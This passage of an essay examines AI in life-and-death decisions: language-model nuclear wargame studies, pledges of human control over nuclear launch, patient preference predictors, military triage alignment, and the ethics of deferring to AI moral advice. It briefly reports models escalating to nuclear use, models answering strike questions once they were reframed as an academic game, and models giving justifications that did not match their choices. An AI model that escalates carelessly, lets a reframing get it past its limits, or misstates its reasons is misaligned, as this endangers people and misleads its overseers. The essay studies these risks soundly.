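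Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, found far less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and to actually use them in under 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them, although its predecessor had used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games.

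Part of the gap comes from what the studies count. Games in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is well short of 95 per cent, so the rules, the deadlines and the models' responses to each other probably account for much of the rest.

The newer study also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A prime minister might also hesitate between two orders before choosing one for her letter, but an official who asked a model once would see a single confident recommendation and not know that the next run might have contradicted it.

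The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy, since the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A change caused by language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same fictional crisis in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

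In the closest comparison with people, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be. The exercise had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether models or experts would be quicker to use nuclear weapons.

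These experiments are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real command centre. Several models in the Japanese study refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, and took part only when the researchers described it as a move in an academic game. Real systems would also have different instructions, documents and safeguards. The experiments are better evidence that a model's choice can easily change with the deadline, the language or a second run, which is reason enough not to rely on one answer.

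These studies also barely address the question in the British letters. Jensen's scenarios are about how far to escalate in a crisis or conflict, and in the Japanese study only one side had nuclear weapons. In a closer test, researchers would tell a model that its country has been destroyed and that the attack is certain, then vary whether the enemy has missiles left, whether the launch was an accident, and how many people retaliation would kill.

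### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have gone further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both commitments. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some promise of this kind.

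The General Assembly's non-binding resolution of 1 December 2025 demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and RSIS, a Singaporean institute, notes that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

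On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal for human control at a UN conference. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

Armed forces are adding AI to the work that comes before a decision. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), which quotes him, warns that the resulting speed could endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. The same organisation argues in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) that governments need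 to turn the general principle into operational safeguards.

The US-Chinese statement is vague enough that Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would probably satisfy its promise, since people switched the system on and people in the bunker sent the order. Even a fully automatic version might pass, because activating it would be a leader's decision. The statement does not specify whether a person must decide after the attack or may decide years before, as British prime ministers do. It also does not specify how long a president must have to think, or whether any of the information must come from a source that the AI has not filtered. A president whose adviser gives them one recommendation and four minutes to consider it would still formally make the decision.

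A more useful commitment would require that a person give each launch order after the attack it answers, and that at least one warning source not depend on the same software as the others. Britain's letters of last resort would fail the first requirement if they contained an order to retaliate that the commander was not free to refuse. Governments could publish such rules without revealing their war plans, though outsiders would find it hard to check compliance.

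The existing promises don't clearly settle whether software could do Petrov's job. He had no power to launch anything, so if software replaced him and passed its warnings straight to the leadership, a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That would be compatible with the US-Chinese statement. The French and British wording might not allow it, because a warning of attack is surely critical to informing the decision.

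## Life support: deciding for a patient who cannot speak

A patient can tell others in advance what to do once she can no longer decide, as a prime minister does in a letter of last resort, except that the patient is deciding about her own life.

Suppose two people are unconscious in intensive care after equally severe strokes. Doctors correctly estimate that each has a 20 per cent chance of waking, and that either would then need help to eat and wash for life. One patient told his family that he would want treatment to stop if his chance of waking fell below 25 per cent. The other said she would want treatment even with a 1 per cent chance, because she would be glad to hear her grandchildren's voices even if she couldn't answer them. The doctors should let the first die and keep treating the second. If a better scan raised both estimates to 22 per cent, neither decision would change.

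Real patients also differ in this way. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most but not all seriously ill people rated incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as no better than death.

Doctors are trained to estimate a patient's chance of waking, but not how much the life that follows would be worth to that patient. That is for the patient to judge, which is why a competent adult may refuse treatment that every doctor recommends. But patients generally can't compel doctors to give treatment they consider futile.

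### Substituted judgement and best interests

When a patient can't speak, someone else must decide, using one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, that person tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, they choose what is best for the patient overall. If a Jehovah's Witness has always refused blood transfusions, substituted judgement rules one out even if it would save his life, whereas a doctor considering only his health would give it. The two standards usually differ less than this, because the patient's preferences matter under both, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out.

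*AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes a common order of steps for deciding on behalf of a patient who cannot speak. Doctors first look for a living will. If there is none, relatives or legal representatives work out what the patient would have wanted. In an emergency that leaves no time for this, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

Most people leave no living will, and many living wills don't fit the situation that arises, so the decision often falls to relatives. According to *I Wish I Knew*, most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and very few of those patients can take part in the decision.

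### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed the evidence on relatives and other surrogates in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so the studies asked people who were still able to answer. A patient might say whether she would want a ventilator if a stroke left her in a coma, and her surrogate would separately predict her answer. The review covered 16 studies, with 19,526 such comparisons from 2,595 pairs, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

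The surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that they did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed those wishes with them. A later review of studies relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. It includes one small study from 1994 in which prior discussion helped.

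Percentages like these can make surrogates look more accurate than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate. After allowing for chance, the researchers found poor agreement in all four of their scenarios, and in one it was slightly worse than guessing.

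In one recent study, 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, so some aren't really trying to predict what the patient would choose. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people think they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. Deciding also distresses surrogates, often for months and sometimes for years, according to a HealthDay report on a review covering 2,854 of them.

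### Predicting a patient's wishes

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model, the patient preference predictor, to help with these decisions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. The model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. Given an unconscious patient's details, it might estimate a 72 per cent probability that she would refuse a ventilator, but someone would still have to decide whether that is high enough to let her die.

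Georg Starke and colleagues built the first such predictor with machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic details, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about personal preferences. The models were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. As with the stroke drug, this accuracy should be judged against how evenly opinion was divided. If 65 per cent of people wanted CPR, a model that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time.

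A model that uses only demographic details must make the same prediction for two retired teachers of the same age and religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed further training a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts or interviews. The model could then give a reason for its prediction. In one example, it cites an email that a man wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. Relatives could read the email and judge whether he meant it, but the prediction might not have been based on that email.

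Nobody has yet tested a full version, as the same team acknowledges in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They are encouraged by simulations of 1,052 people that researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve, but this figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation that does 85 per cent as well gets 68 per cent of them right, which is the same as the surrogates' score.

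### Fifteen people train a proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) let 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, try out a proxy of this kind. Most had experienced serious illness themselves or in someone close to them, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Each person told an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and cost they would accept to live longer.

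The participants then decided whether they would want CPR in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. After each decision, they read the agent's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and could correct it for the next round.

They agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 per cent, but only 56 matched the choice they had made beforehand. In the other nine cases, people read the agent's reasons and changed their answer to agree with it. The lower figure is the relevant one for a proxy, because an unconscious patient can't be persuaded.

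| Source of the prediction | Matched the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Surrogates in the 2006 review | 68% |
| Swiss models, at best | 70.6% |
| Singapore agent | 74.7% (56 of 75) |
| Commonest answer to each Singapore scenario | 70.7% (53 of 75) |

The first three figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different people answering different questions. The last two rows can be compared with each other. Giving everyone the group's most common answer would have done almost as well as the agent, although the agent had no way of knowing what that answer was. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the agent understood its users as individuals.

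The agent would have to understand reasons like those of one participant who had lost her husband. She chose CPR in four of the five situations, even though she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. The agent's choice differed from hers twice.

People also disagreed about how much power such an agent should have. One woman said she would trust it over her doctor, and thought it might be better than relatives who "want you to live no matter what". A man who had agreed with four of its five recommendations still said that a bot should not make such a painful decision. Sim and colleagues favour using it as an advocate that presents the patient's wishes but does not have the final say. Under Singaporean law, even a human proxy does not have the final say on resuscitation, because doctors must consider the patient's best interests and need not follow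 the proxy.

### A prediction is not a choice

The oldest objection to these predictors is that they replace the patient's own values with those of people who resemble her, so she has no part in making the prediction, even if it is correct. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* holds that decisions about her treatment should reflect what she values, not correlations with race, age or income.

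Training a language model on her own words answers only part of this objection, because she didn't write her emails as medical instructions, and the model may fall back on the most common views in its original training data. A better reply is that a brother's guess isn't her choice either. If she left no instructions, the people at her bedside can only try to come as close as possible to what she would have wanted.

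The objection is stronger as a reason to ask people while they can still answer. The ethicist Mertes argues that a living will is a simpler and more efficient tool than a predictor. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouragement have persuaded few people to write one, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. They welcome a proposal that could satisfy both sides. The software would draft a living will from data about a person, who would then correct and sign it while competent. The decision would be the person's own, although the nine reversals in Singapore suggest that a persuasive draft could also change it.

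It is also unclear whether a predictor should follow what a patient would say or his deeper values. Suppose a man would refuse an injection only because needles terrify him. Earp and colleagues think the system should follow his deeper values and recommend the injection, and that seems right. But researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with what people say they would choose, so they would count that recommendation as an error.

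### What the family loses

A second worry is that relatives will lose their say to a prediction. A son who disagrees with it may feel that he must prove his case, and doctors might consult the software instead of him. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many wanted surrogates to control how treatment decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

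Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the system unless the patient was known to have wanted it, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. A disagreement might even help by leading the son to ask whether he is defending his father's wishes or his own.

The son is also entitled to a hearing, however well he predicts his father's wishes, because he may know that his father changed his mind last month and because he will have to live with what happens. But he shouldn't be able to keep his father alive in a condition his father would have hated. Some patients, though, would have wanted their family's feelings to count. Respecting the woman who chose CPR for her children's sake means giving their peace of mind as much weight as she did.

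### When a prognosis makes itself true

We have assumed so far that the prognosis is correct, but in practice hospitals may be unable to tell whether it was. After a cardiac arrest, many patients stay unconscious for days, and doctors often withdraw treatment while recovery may still be possible.

Suppose software classifies 100 such patients as beyond hope, but 10 would wake if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, they all die, and every prediction looks correct in the records. A new model trained on those records would predict that patients like these never wake. At Minab, a fresh satellite image would have exposed the false entry, but here acting on the prediction destroys the evidence against it. A preference predictor would not catch the error. If a man wanted treatment as long as he had at least a 5 per cent chance of waking, doctors who believed his chance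 was zero would let him die and think they had followed his wishes.

Researchers can reduce the problem by treating the outcome as unknown whenever doctors withdrew treatment, and by studying places where doctors rarely withdraw it. If the families of 20 of the 100 patients insist on continuing treatment and two of those patients wake, researchers can see the software's mistake, though these 20 may already have been healthier than the rest. Doctors can also wait longer before making a prognosis.

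Doctors make self-fulfilling predictions too, so this isn't a reason to prefer their forecasts. But doctors disagree, and a patient whom one gives up on may survive under another's care. If hundreds of hospitals followed the same model, fewer patients would survive to show that it was wrong.

### A patient who asks a machine to decide

Suppose a competent woman with no close family tests an AI system for several months, then signs a request that it decide about her life support if she can't. When the Harvard Gazette (2025) asked a medical ethicist whether humans should always make such decisions, she said that "always" is a very strong word, but that she would be hard-pressed to say we should ever "give away our humanity" in high-consequence decisions.

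This is the hardest case for a ban on delegation. The woman may refuse life support altogether, leave the decision to a nephew she hardly knows, or ask doctors to stop after 14 days whatever her condition. If the law lets her set a fixed time limit, there must be a special reason to forbid her from leaving the decision to a system that has learned what she cares about.

Her consent gives the system an authority that accuracy alone could not, because the decision was hers to hand over. It also largely answers the objection about prediction from similar people. If she understands how the predictor works and wants doctors to use it, they are following her own choice. She might even accept a slightly less accurate system to spare a friend months of distress.

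John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up. This woman gives up much less, because the request takes effect only when she can no longer choose. But by then she can't change her mind, and the company may have replaced the model she tested. One of the Singapore participants said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent. The request should therefore name a version or set rules for updates, and should lapse after a few years unless she renews it.

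It also matters whether the patient has asked the system to predict her wishes or to do whatever it judges best. She can check its predictions against her own answers while she is well. She has no such check on its judgement of what is best, and is trusting it as a moral adviser.

Even with the woman's consent, doctors would have to check that the system had the right patient and a current scan, and someone would need the power to stop it if it malfunctioned. That person should not overrule the system merely because he would have chosen differently, or her request would mean nothing. The hospital would be responsible for running the system properly, and the manufacturer for any defects. With these safeguards, a ban seems hard to justify, although most legal systems would have to change before a program could act as her proxy.

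None of this helps to justify letting a machine decide on the strike against the commander asleep in an apartment block. He may have accepted the risk of attack by taking up arms, but he didn't agree to let his enemy's software choose the moment, and his neighbours didn't agree to either. They haven't consented to an officer's decision either, so the lack of consent alone doesn't show that an officer should decide. The army needs some other justification whether an officer or a machine decides. A preference predictor wouldn't help, because the neighbours' wishes are easy to predict and a strike would go ahead despite them.

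### Matching the medic

People wounded in a disaster usually haven't agreed to any particular method of triage, the choice of whom to treat first. In its *In the Moment* programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies whether people will delegate such choices to an AI that shares their values. The programme focuses on decisions that experts disagree about.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first work out how a particular medic decides. They measured four attributes: how far a medic favours patients who weren't to blame for what happened, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

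*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains how the company's system then imitates the medic. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own score. If a medic scores 0.8 on favouring the blameless, and the model rates two options 0.9 and 0.2, the system picks the first because its rating is 0.1 from the medic's score, while the second is 0.6 away.

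*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a related dataset that draws on interviews with triage experts and covers attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates another of these attributes, "moral desert", with a scene in which a thief and a man who tried to stop him are both hurt. When the system was set to a high level of moral desert, it changed its decision and first treated the man who had tried to stop the thief, because he had more "moral merit".

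To test delegation, DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a human, an aligned AI and an ordinary AI without saying which was which. McVay and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff chose the aligned AI over the ordinary one in 85 per cent of forced choices. The staff also trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was about 0.22, so resemblance explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

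Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in October 2025. Its medics judged a "lead medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The American programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Kitware describes the phase's aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation".

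In a forced choice between two AIs, nobody can answer "neither, I'll do it myself", so the 85 per cent figure doesn't show that 85 per cent of medics would hand over triage. Medics in a blind trial like Dstl's don't know they are judging an AI, so their answers can't show whether they would still delegate to it once they found out. A triage AI with a medic's exact priorities could still misread a wound, so shared values alone don't make delegation sensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that one must also consider how accurate the system's beliefs are and which actions are open to it.

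The programme also matches the AI to the medic, whereas a preference predictor tries to match the patient. A medic who favours her own unit will probably trust an AI that does the same, but a wounded prisoner would have good reason not to. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 permits priority in treating the wounded only for urgent medical reasons, so a military medic should not act on some of the priorities that this technology can copy. Researchers could show the same decisions to civilians and to soldiers from other units, who might one day be among the wounded.

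## Machine moral advice: deferring to a reliable adviser

A patient can test a preference predictor against her own answers, but she can't test a moral adviser this way, because a good one is sometimes right when she is wrong. A reliable moral adviser would also make it harder to separate establishing facts from deciding what to do about them. If "this strike would be wrong" can be true, and an AI system can reliably identify when it is, an officer could treat it as another verified claim, like the commander's address.

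Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) produced some of the best-known evidence that language models give good moral advice. In their first study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, slightly above those by other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his New York Times column. Raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that nuance was the only quality on which raters saw no significant difference.

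### High ratings and correct advice

These ratings show what people thought of the advice. A hospital can check patients' opinions of a doctor against how many patients recover, but nobody has a comparable record of which of Appiah's readers did the right thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is wrongheaded to assume that crowd workers' casual judgments of a dilemma are more reliable than Appiah's considered ones.

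Style also affects ratings. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. In an earlier comparison, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to stylistic language.

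A deeper problem is that raters may share a moral error, and an adviser could get top ratings by making the same error. In a society that accepted slavery, 900 readers would probably have given high marks to advice to treat slaves considerately and low marks to advice to free them.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with two other weaknesses. They used 20 "Ethicist" dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen Appiah's answers, and their raters included clergy and academics who work on ethics. Raters who compared the model's answer with Appiah's without knowing the sources preferred the model's 57 per cent of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so experts in general could easily prefer Appiah's answers.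 Expert ratings are better evidence than a crowd's, but they are still opinions about whether the advice was useful.

People may also follow moral advice for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as being stuck and glad of any answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. The researchers think the difficulty of the dilemma explains this better than the chatbot's skill at arguing.

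### Does the adviser agree with itself?

Testing whether an adviser is consistent is easier than testing whether it is correct, and an adviser that contradicts itself can't always be right. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give the example of a model choosing among three military targets of equal value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage allied tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits its choices, even if it gives a sensible explanation for each one.

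The researchers gave five models pairs of moral violations at six levels of severity and asked which was worse, presenting every pair in both orders. In 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices, a single ranking correctly described which violation the model more often judged worse. The model followed a ranking at least nine times in ten in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five seem to have a neat moral hierarchy much like most people's, but that hierarchy matched none of the individual sets.

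These results are bad for anyone who wants a reliable adviser, but Wasson and colleagues measured the models' first word, before any reasoning. People also change their moral answers when the order changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 1.35 million trials of ten frontier models on 20 dilemmas. Every configuration showed some bias from the form of the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, was strongly swayed by the words "yes" and "no" and by which came first. But when models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions agreed well with their ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). An officer would therefore learn more by asking what the model would do than by asking it to approve or reject a strike.

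However, greater consistency doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to produce arguments that it would rate highly.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the side of whoever was telling the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
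| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and more decisive, but no less likely to side with the narrator and slightly worse at fables. A larger model might respond differently. For an officer, the worrying result is the model's tendency to side with the narrator (middle row), because the adviser usually hears about a strike from the people who want to carry it out.

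The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind on a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. He and his co-authors want testers to use unfamiliar cases and vary both relevant and irrelevant details (UAB Reporter, 2026), much like removing the deputy or renaming the street in the case of the sleeping commander. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most existing tests instead check whether models match human verdicts. A model's explanation can't show whether it is morally competent either, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models systematically gave justifications that didn't fit the action they chose.

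May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but says future ones might be, so the present failures don't answer the challenge in principle. Even if a later model passed all these tests, the meaning of "verified" for its verdict would depend on what moral claims are.

### Verification under three views of morality

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a model could be correct about a strike when everyone else was wrong, but this would be hard to show. Wrongness can't be measured directly, so testers would have to begin with cases in which almost everyone is confident of the answer, such as killing 300 people to hit one lookout. A model can pass those by repeating what people write, so its score may be weak evidence of how well it judges contested cases.

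Training a program on experts' judgements doesn't avoid the difficulty. An early program called MedEthEx learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would say. A moral realist would still need to know whether the trainer was right.

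A better test might be to train a model only on texts from before 1700 and ask it about slavery, torture and the rights of women. If its unpopular verdicts repeatedly matched those that people reached after centuries of argument, that would be some evidence that it was tracking more than opinion. The test assumes that later generations judged better, which a realist can believe but would have to defend. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, compares a possible moral AI to AlphaGo, the program whose unfamiliar moves professional Go players began to study. But AlphaGo's moves won games, and we have no comparable way to check whether an unfamiliar moral verdict is an insight or a blunder.

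Solving this problem would close part of the gap between fact and decision. "We ought not to strike" follows from "this strike would be wrong", because the premise already contains the moral claim that Hume found missing. A reliable report that a strike would not be wrong would settle much less, because the officer would still have to decide whether to order it, just as Scharre's soldiers would still have had to decide whether to shoot even if the law allowed it.

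Expressivism is the modern form of the non-cognitivism mentioned earlier. Expressivists hold that someone who calls a strike wrong is mainly expressing an attitude against it, not describing it. In the philosopher Allan Gibbard's version, to conclude that one ought not to strike is roughly to plan not to. A machine could verify many facts that bear on this plan, including whether the officer would change her mind if she met the neighbours, but checking facts could not confirm the plan itself, and so could not confirm the moral judgement. Little separates that judgement from the decision, however, because an officer who sincerely adopts the machine's verdict has already made up her mind.

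Expressivists can still talk about moral truth and about better and worse judges, as Simon Blackburn does. But when they call an adviser reliable, they are partly endorsing how it forms its attitudes, and that endorsement is another moral judgement.

Verification would be easiest under relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or a person. Researchers can study those standards through surveys, laws and what people actually condemn. A model trained on much of what a society has written might describe its standards better than any member could, and Dillion's ratings would be decent evidence of how well it described American ones. But someone must still choose whose standards count. The attacking army and the commander's neighbours may have very different standards for how many of those neighbours may die, and a model could describe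 both correctly without showing the officer which to follow.

Of these views, therefore, only realism implies that a machine's discovery could settle by logic alone that a strike must not happen, but realism also makes the discovery hardest to check.

### Hills and Enoch on moral deference

Philosophers who debate moral deference mostly set that difficulty aside and suppose we have found an adviser who is right. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but if she takes the friend's word that eating them is wrong, many people feel she should have thought about it herself.

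Hills's explanation is that the person who defers lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a strike is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar strike. Being told that the strike is wrong gives her none of these abilities. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his act has no moral worth.

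Hills thinks moral deference is sometimes acceptable, both for children and for adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms, and should have believed the women who pointed them out. For people like him, deferring is less than ideal but may be the best they can do.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even required. He grants that there is something "fishy" about deference, and traces this to the absence of the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. We would like an officer to hold fire because she is horrified at what the bomb would do to the children next door, not merely because she has learned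 that the strike is wrong.

His argument seems stronger than Hills's for lethal decisions, because understanding mostly improves the officer's character and the moral worth of her acts, while her mistakes harm the neighbours. If she is right about 80 per cent of hard cases and an adviser is right about 95 per cent, she will make 20 mistakes in every 100 such cases if she decides alone, and 5 if she follows the adviser. Fifteen extra mistakes are a lot to accept so that she can think the cases through herself.

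But she shouldn't necessarily defer every time they disagree. Suppose that each strike is either right or wrong and that their errors are independent. The adviser is right and she is wrong in 19 per cent of cases, and the reverse happens in 4 per cent, so when they disagree the adviser is right about 83 per cent of the time. But suppose she recognises a kind of case that she judges correctly 99 per cent of the time, perhaps because she grew up in the town and knows what a white sheet on a roof means there. If the adviser is no better than usual at these cases, she is right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements about them.

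This supports the view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that people should add an AI system's output to their total evidence rather than let it replace their own judgement. It also shows a practical use for what Hills calls moral understanding, since an officer who can't follow the reasons will rarely notice that a case is unusual. The calculation assumes that somebody knows the 95 per cent figure, so the problem of verification remains.

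### Raz's test for authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz asked when we should follow somebody else's directive instead of weighing the reasons ourselves. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is normally legitimate if people would comply better with the reasons they already have by following it than by trying to act on those reasons directly. A driver who wants to avoid killing anyone does better by obeying traffic lights than by judging each junction for herself. The officer already has a reason to spare the neighbours, and an authority in this sense helps her act on it.

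The test does not rule out a machine adviser, but whether one passes depends on the person it advises and the subject. A model might pass for a new lieutenant judging whether a wounded man is surrendering, but fail for a veteran who has seen fighters fake surrender in the same valley.

Raz also set a limit for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Parents might choose a better husband for their daughter than she would, but the choice should be hers. This limit supports the patient who wants to decide about her own life support, even if she decides badly. It gives the officer much less support, because the commander's neighbours are not part of her private life, and her interest in making up her own mind is much weaker than their interest in staying alive. A people may have a stronger claim to decide for itself whether to go to war, but for an individual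 strike, Raz's limit offers little support to those who want a human to decide.

Stephen Darwall has objected that Raz's test is not enough to establish authority. I might save more sensibly if I obeyed a pensions expert, but that doesn't entitle her to give me orders. The objection seems right. An officer might have excellent reason to do what the model recommends, and might even be reckless to ignore it, but that wouldn't entitle the model to command her.

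### Calculation and judgement

Another reply is that machines only calculate, so they can't have moral judgement worth deferring to. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by computation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He also wrote that during the Vietnam War, computers that their operators did not understand had in effect selected which hamlets to bomb.

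Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes reach correct decisions in a court or a clinic, but thought it would do so on grounds no human being should accept. He believed that much of what people know comes from having a body, growing up among others and facing the same problems as they do. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* makes a related point against Hills, arguing that her list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-personal experience.

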